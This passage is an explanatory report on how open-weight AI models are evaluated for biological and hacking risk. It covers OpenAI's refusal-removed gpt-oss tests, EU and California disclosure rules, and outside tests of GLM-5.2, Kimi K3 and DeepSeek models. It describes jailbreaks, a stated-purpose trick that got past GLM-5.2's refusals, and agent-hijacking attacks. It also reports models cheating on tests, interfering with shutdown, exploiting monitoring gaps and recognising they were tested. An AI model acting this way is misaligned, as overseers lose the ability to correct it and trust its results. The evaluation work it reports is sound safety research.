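One test, built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its ability. The version trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The model was weaker at practical laboratory work. In another test, which involved finding errors in written laboratory procedures, the harmful version scored below the human baseline of 54 percent even after extra training on this skill. Only about a fifth of experts would beat that baseline. OpenAI also built a test from 52 procedures that biologists had used themselves and that were not available online, so that no model could look up the answers.

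OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the closed model o3, which it had placed below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version.

| Test | Harmful gpt-oss against o3 | Harmful gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
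| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology. Its tests do not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3, which came out too late.

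Overall, the harmful gpt-oss was the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, though usually by a small margin. The comparison probably overstates its lead, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain every competitor the same way and retrained only its own model. A harmful version of Kimi K2 might have closed the gap. On most tests, at least one of the other ordinary models scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without web browsing, or better.

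These tests are also why researchers count gpt-oss among the failures of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology.

### The hacking results

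OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges, similar to the hidden-text exercises in Meta's later framework, then tested it on harder challenges from professional competitions. The score rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks that a model had to explore and attack in several steps. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of them without hints.

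Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded group could pay for that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The extra training helped so little partly because the ordinary gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect any long task, and developers work hard to fix them for commercial reasons. A later open model could therefore be much better at hacking without being trained for it, so OpenAI's reassuring result is weak evidence about the models that followed.

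### From the results to the release

Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons for regarding the release as low-risk. The first was that even the harmful versions generally did no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The second was that gpt-oss would add at most a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download. For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models, so it relied on the first argument. The results contributed to the decision to release, as did other factors such as the available safeguards.

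OpenAI sought outside help with the evidence. SecureBio collaborated on the four additional biology tests, and according to the paper, SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang gave feedback. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI reached its conclusion without external oversight. They are right that the decision had no such oversight, since nobody outside the company could have stopped the release.

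OpenAI went furthest of the three developers. It set the High threshold before seeing the scores, delayed the release to run more tests, and tested the version of the model that an attacker would have. The scores were below the threshold, so OpenAI never had to show that it would cancel an open release.

### How much depends on the comparison

The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive when a model already has a close substitute, as gpt-oss arguably did in Kimi K2. If so, withholding gpt-oss would do little to stop attackers, but it would keep researchers from studying the model and small companies from building on it. Comparing a model with existing ones also guards against exaggerated fears. Almost any capable model can explain textbook biology, which could look alarming in a test without a baseline.

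Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave marginal risk more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company can do so little once the weights are out. This reason is slightly odd, since a release that cannot be undone seems to call for more caution, while a comparison with existing models usually makes release easier to justify. The best reading is that a permanent release matters most when it adds something existing models don't.

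How much gpt-oss adds depends on what people are assumed to have already. If they have only the open web, which was Meta's baseline in 2024, all the useful help from gpt-oss would count. If they also have o3, a leading closed model, only help beyond what o3 provides would count. But OpenAI can watch how people use o3 and close accounts, while an attacker with gpt-oss works unobserved, so two models with the same score can differ in how dangerous they are. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, noting that its scores don't account for how easy a model is to run or retrain.

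Other open models are the most natural baseline, but also the least stable. Suppose experts score 60 on a biology test, the best open model scores 40, and every developer releases a model only if it beats the best open one by no more than 4 points. If each new model gains the full 4 points, the fifth scores 60, and the public can download expert-level help even though every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit of 50 would have required developers to withhold the third model, which scored 52. Özcan and colleagues call the basis for OpenAI's decision a moving target for this reason, and OpenAI itself warned that a series of releases could reach High without any clear jump.

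A further problem with using other companies' models as the baseline is that, if every developer does so, the least cautious one effectively sets the standard for the rest. DeepSeek's published safety report on R1 contains no test of how much the model could help with a biological weapon. An updated version of R1, released a few months after the original, was one of the models OpenAI used to judge whether gpt-oss would add any danger. OpenAI measured that version carefully, but it was in the baseline because DeepSeek had released it without publicly justifying the decision.

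The objection weakens OpenAI's second reason more than its first, because the High threshold does not change when DeepSeek publishes a model. gpt-oss would have passed that test even if no other open model had existed. OpenAI can still rewrite the threshold, as Meta did with its own framework, but a developer that relied on marginal risk alone would have no such threshold at all. Zhang adds that even an honest comparison can mislead, since it requires a shared view of what attackers could do without the model, which is often hard to establish.

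### Who repeated the test?

OpenAI hoped other developers would use its method to guide their own open releases. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, but Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented a comparable evaluation.

Meta has since come closest by promising, in its 2026 framework, to test retrained models, but it did not mention any such tests when it announced Muse Spark Open. There is no sign that Google has published such a test for Gemma, or that NVIDIA or Mistral has for its own models, though they may have run tests privately. DeepSeek adopted the comparison with reference models in 2026, when it set conditions for releasing weights.

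Cost explains some of this. OpenAI used its best training methods, data that took expert knowledge to assemble, and enough computing power to imitate a well-funded attacker, which a small company might not manage. But much of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals, one of the cheapest steps and one that hobbyists routinely take within weeks of a new model's release. Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba could easily afford to test a version without refusals and publish the score. They are more likely deterred because a bad score would force them to either delay the release or explain publicly why they had gone ahead.

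## 2025 and 2026: legal duties and the reports published with a model

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the European Union's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect. Before those duties applied, a developer could publish a long safety report with a model, a page of benchmark scores or nothing. The EU and California now require some reporting at release, but their strictest rules depend on how much computing power went into training a model, and several well-known open models fall below the thresholds.

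### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a "systemic risk".

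Only open-weight models with a free and open-source licence can qualify for the exception to the documentation duty (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). A model under the permissive MIT licence can qualify, but one whose licence forbids certain uses, as Meta's Llama licence does, probably can't. An open developer that tries to restrict misuse through its licence may therefore have to produce more documentation.

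The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider then has to test the model for severe risks and reduce them, even if it releases the weights openly. It must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, though it can argue that its model is an exception.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, requires a model report in which the company describes the model, its tests, its safeguards and any outside evaluation, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attack, including retraining, to a degree appropriate to how the company releases the model.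 But the report goes to the AI Office, and the company has to publish at most a summary, so a developer could comply fully while telling the public very little.

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce these duties. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reported that, in March 2026, one of the office's officials said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory data summary. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent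 questions to more than 30 companies by 1 September. Such questions can lead to a formal investigation. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and the original DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The basic report includes information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law makes no exception for open weights. New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents from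 January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028.

California's report is shorter than the EU's, but anyone can read it, including the companies that host a downloaded model.

### Who signed the code and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies signed the code when it opened for signature. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list includes Mistral, Google, OpenAI and IBM, all of which release open-weight models. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list includes neither NVIDIA nor any Chinese developer.

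Mistral and IBM signed the code but had not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, while Meta and NVIDIA had published frameworks but did not sign. Signing requires little of a developer whose models are all below the systemic-risk threshold, because the code's safety chapter does not yet apply to it.

Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, so the missing Chinese signatures do not put those companies beyond its reach. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including DeepSeek. Whether the stricter duties apply to a particular Chinese model depends largely on its training compute. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is:

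operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which saves a great deal of computing. The developers' own figures give these estimates:

| | Llama 3.1, largest version | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
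| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Above the EU threshold (10^25)? | Yes | No |
| Above California's threshold (10^26)? | No | No |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Training R1 from V3 added comparatively little. R1 also has an MIT licence, so it could qualify for the EU's exception from the documentation duty. DeepSeek could therefore legally have released R1, which people downloaded more than 10 million times, with almost no safety information.

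Newer models use more compute, and in April 2026 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's compute threshold within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. Raising it would spare developers of ordinary models a lot of work, but it would also exempt some strong open models from the safety duties. Chinese developers have the most to gain from a higher threshold because they have less hardware and have learned to train good models with fewer operations. A threshold based on what a model can do would still cover strong models trained with less compute, though regulators would find it harder to apply before release.

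### What a full report contains

The fullest model reports come from closed developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were substantially ahead of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which all had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment. Open release can't be the whole reason for the difference, since xAI keeps its leading models closed.

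A full report from Anthropic, for example, can run to well over a hundred pages. It covers refusals and jailbreaks, attacks on the model when it works as an agent, signs of deception or sabotage, and dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. It compares the results with the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, names outside testers and describes the safeguards the company will run on its own servers. Even these reports have gaps, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest risk assessment.

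OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss and DeepSeek's peer-reviewed report on R1 appeared six weeks apart in 2025 and allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Item | Full report on a closed model | OpenAI on gpt-oss, August 2025 | DeepSeek on R1, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | With the model | With the model | Eight months after the weights |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with and without DeepSeek's filter |
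| Help with biological weapons and hacking | Yes | Yes, with details in a separate paper | Tests only whether the model answers harmful questions |
| Deception or sabotage | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold set in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version retrained by an attacker | Rarely needed | Yes | No |
| Safeguards around the model | The developer's own filters and monitoring | Advice to companies that build on it | The filter's design, for others to copy |
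| Outside involvement | Named testers | One testing partner and several advisers | Journal reviewers |

OpenAI's documents cover most of what a closed developer reports and also include the test of a retrained version. OpenAI could reuse the tests and staff it had for its closed models, while DeepSeek had less to reuse. DeepSeek's report is in one respect more useful than closed developers' reports usually are, because it gives separate scores with and without the filter, so a company that plans to host R1 can see how much protection it would have to add.

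Both documents are now more than a year old, but Meta's release of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report suggests that prompt reporting is still not routine.

### Ten popular open models

Casper and colleagues checked how often developers of open models report on safeguards designed for open release. Using Hugging Face's download figures for 15 October 2025, they picked the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a language model that year, and took each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model or model family. They read the technical reports and model cards for any mention of five safeguards.

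| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous or harmful material from training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing a version that someone has tampered with | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to identify the model or trace modified copies | 0 |

Of the six reports that mention data, IBM's has a section on the subject, those from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft have a paragraph each, and those from Google and Alibaba have one to three sentences. Some of these passages concern data for the later stages of training, and filtering data at those stages gives less protection against tampering than filtering it from the start.

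All five American developers mentioned data filtering, but only one of the four Chinese ones did. DeepSeek, Z.ai and a group at Renmin University of China said nothing about any of the five safeguards, and neither did South Korea's LG. The sample is small and leaves out Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and MiniMax. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and they did not judge how well any safeguard worked. They also did not count ordinary refusal training or separate classifiers such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so a company could mention few of the five safeguards and still have done substantial safety work.

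The empty rows probably have different causes. Developers have little to report on tamper-resistant training because it doesn't yet work well. When outside teams attack these defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps of retraining, and an attacker may be able to run thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars. Staged release, by contrast, requires only that a company run its own service, so its absence from all ten reports more likely reflects commercial priorities.

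### Five hundred model cards

A model card on Hugging Face is often the only document a company reads before using an open model. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on the site on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for words related to the risks of generative AI, using a list based on a US government taxonomy. They also checked each model's licence and looked for an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

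Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. The cards of 288 models contained at least one term related to information security, and those of 256 contained at least one related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Only 106 models had an acceptable use policy.

The count of 256 is less encouraging than it sounds, because a word search can find a topic but can't show whether the developer tested for it. Longer cards are also more likely to contain the right words. When Chae and colleagues examined the content, they found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without naming a test or the conditions under which the model failed. Such a warning would be of little help to a hospital choosing between two models, since it is true of both.

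The amount of safety content in a model card depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Users apparently don't reward careful documentation, at least not by downloading those models more often, so the market seems less likely to improve model cards without pressure from regulators or hosting sites.

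Cards also leave out where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a new model on another model's answers, and the new model can pick up the other's patterns of refusing or failing to refuse. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. DeepSeek has been more open than most. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such answers on purpose in the final phase of pre-training.

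Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences that Chae and colleagues examined do not mention it. Qwen models made up 19 percent of their sample, and most of them have an Apache licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify them for any purpose. A user who breaks the policy may never have seen it, and could point to a licence that permits the use.

### 857 Chinese releases

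SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has done the largest count so far. It looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives most of the figures below. The rest are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

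| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 remaining releases probably came with some statement about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. For example, a company might have published one score for a whole series without saying which version it tested.

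The 3.6 percent figure understates how much the companies disclose. An average of 95 releases per company suggests that SemiAnalysis counted many small variants separately. If a company released each model family in ten sizes and published a safety report on only the largest, it would have reported on every family but on only 10 percent of its releases. The count also goes back to 2021, when detailed safety reports were rare everywhere, and includes closed models as well as open ones.

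The companies may also have run tests they never published. Many of the 813 models may have been tested under China's content standard or for CAICT's anonymised ratings, though passing the content standard would reveal little about the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover.

The small number of safety results available at launch is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on how many variants SemiAnalysis counted. Nine companies together published nine such results in almost six years. Even if each company had released only two important models a year since the start of 2024, about 49 in all, and all nine results were for those models, fewer than one in five would have had a safety result at launch. Later results still help researchers and later users, as DeepSeek's report on R1 did, but they don't help people decide whether to install a model on the day it is released.

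SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so we cannot tell from its figures whether Western open developers do better. The closest comparison is the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 AI agents built mainly in the United States and China. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four of them (13 percent). But an agent is a product built on a model, and some of the other 26 may run on models that have their own reports. Counting by product makes Western companies look worse, much as counting every variant does for Chinese companies.

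A fairer comparison would take each company's leading open model from every year since 2024 and record whether safety results were available on the day of release, and whether they covered dangerous capabilities or only refusals. OpenAI would do well on gpt-oss. Meta would get credit for Llama 3.1 in 2024 but probably not for its open models of 2025. DeepSeek would get no credit for R1, because its report came months later. DeepSeek has promised to add a safety statement to its model cards, which would count only if it included test results.

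## 2025 and 2026: outside tests of leading Chinese open models

Governments, nonprofits and competitors have filled in some of what Chinese developers left out of their reports by testing the models themselves.

CAISI, the testing centre within the American standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models first. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

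In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month. The model solved 40 percent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. CAISI also found that the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. It reported no results on whether the model would refuse to help with an attack.

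### Measuring the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two open models AISI thought most likely to be in the lead. For each, AISI looked for a closed model with about the same score and counted the months between the two releases.

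AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on longer simulated attacks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

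| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Closest closed model on the network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one run at the network attack | $46 | $1.19 |

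In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. CAISI used different benchmarks and also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to Opus 4.6's.

AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from only a few simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is bad at following a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier than a well-run company's network. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

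Cost matters as much as the lag, since repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill. A run with either version of Opus cost about $85, enough for roughly 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the open models through their developers.

AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is no shorter than AISI's estimate, but Epoch AI used a different index, so the two figures don't show that the gap has stopped closing.

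Estimates of the lag can also differ for the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for V4 Pro than AISI found on its short tasks, mainly because CAISI measured overall ability rather than hacking alone.

To compare models that have not all taken the same tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures:

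chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. On CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task 20 percent of the time would then solve it about 71 percent of the time.

### Does GLM-5.2 refuse?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without publishing any results on its hacking skills or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported results on both. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers with no added filter, so its results apply to the downloaded model and may not apply to Z.ai's own service.

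| What CAISI asked for | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Help with hacking, in 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose | Refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| Working attacks on known software flaws, in 10 long tasks | Never refused |
| Answers to sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models |

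The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the test tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reported. SaferAI judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The results of the two evaluations are compatible. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while its long tasks simply asked for a working attack. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on the stated purpose, which an attacker has no reason to state honestly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that claiming to protect one's company from attack was enough to get past the model's refusals. By contrast, the elaborate public jailbreaks in CAISI's tests often made the answers less detailed.

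A model that refuses all such work would also frustrate defenders, who need to know whether a flaw is exploitable. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Papadatos has the better argument about organisations that are slow to install fixes, but an open model did help Hugging Face when closed ones would not.

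Closed models can also be jailbroken. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

CAISI found one strength in GLM-5.2, its resistance to agent hijacking. These attacks hide instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email, to make it act for the attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to it, though not as long as closed American models. Z.ai may therefore have done safety work that it never described.

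Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, two years after promising one in Seoul. The company did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings or respond to Axios.

### Kimi K3: a test before the download

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

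For the first test, the institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

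Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points may reflect the test set-up. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. How reliably it could do so is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

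Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The closed American models also attempted the tasks, but only because the institutes tested versions with the developers' server-side safeguards turned off. The published gap is therefore a difference in what the models can do, not in what a criminal could get them to do. Someone might have found Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger closed model that constantly refused.

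In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) took the results to mean that Kimi K3 roughly matched American models from six months earlier. The institutes wrote only that it performed "significantly below" the latest American models. They called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting set-up limited which tests they could run, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

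Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. It used a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The order of events gave outsiders a short chance to warn about the model before anyone could download it, but no power to delay the release.

Testing through a hosting service can also inflate refusal rates. Anzen Research, a small independent group that audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting company's filters. If a host blocks a question before it reaches the model, a tester may record a refusal that would not occur when running the downloaded weights.

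### A competitor tests GLM-5.3

CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete working attacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had first announced in its own Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

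Anthropic had a commercial interest in the finding because it competes with Z.ai. It also had reason to defend its earlier decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, which it made because it expected this kind of ability to spread. The comparison also favors closed models, since Claude's safeguards can include filters on Anthropic's servers. But an attacker faces a similar choice, and the low resistance agrees with what CAISI and SaferAI had found in GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

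Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published results in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. If a model cheats by using a forbidden shortcut to find the answer, a tester who doesn't read the record of what it did may credit it with a skill it lacks.

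### Chinese monitors that name the models

CAICT, the state-linked institute that rates Chinese models, anonymised most of its results. Two private Chinese groups have been more open.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote China's framework with red lines, runs a platform that tests models from 15 developers for risks from hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. It gives each model a risk index for each area, combining what the model can do with how well it resists misuse or behaves safely. A very capable model can therefore still have a low risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform's first results, from 2025, in which the GPT and Claude families were both very capable and low-risk. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year covered, then improved for hacking.

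That first edition also tracked the highest index any model had reached. Over a year, this record rose by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The record can never fall, even if most new models are getting safer. It is still a reasonable measure for open-weight models, because a criminal can choose the worst one available and keep using it.

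In the platform's report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform between the two reports, on 19 July, so new tests or scoring methods may explain part of the increase. More capable models probably explain some of it too, given what CAISI and AISI found that summer.

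A combined index can fall because the developer trained the model to refuse more or filtered the training data, and the index alone doesn't show which. This matters when the weights are public, because the effects of filtering are likely to last longer after someone downloads the model.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). The model was safer than earlier versions of V4 in several tests but still sometimes interfered with shutdown or exploited gaps in monitoring. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

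Fangcun used DeepSeek's public programming interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. This protects its independence, but it also means the results describe DeepSeek's service on those dates. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which may have changed its behaviour. Anzen Research found the same in Kimi K3. Hacking tests are less affected, because a model that completes an attack has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test.

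### What outsiders can't do for the developer

Outside tests can serve some of the purposes of a model report, sometimes better than the report itself, because testers put several companies' models through the same exercises and have less reason to favor any of them. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI built its own software benchmark so that no model could have trained on the answers, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than the older Opus 4.6.

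But the results usually arrive late. CAISI (2026) states that it finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released its findings on 17 July, a month after the weights came out. Anyone who installed the model in June did so without those findings. Only the developer could have tested the model before its release, unless it gave outsiders early access. The developer is also the only one that knows what it removed from the training data.

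The evaluations also do not test the worst case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and described the result as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI or AISI could train a harmful version of any model they download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though that takes more money and specialist data.

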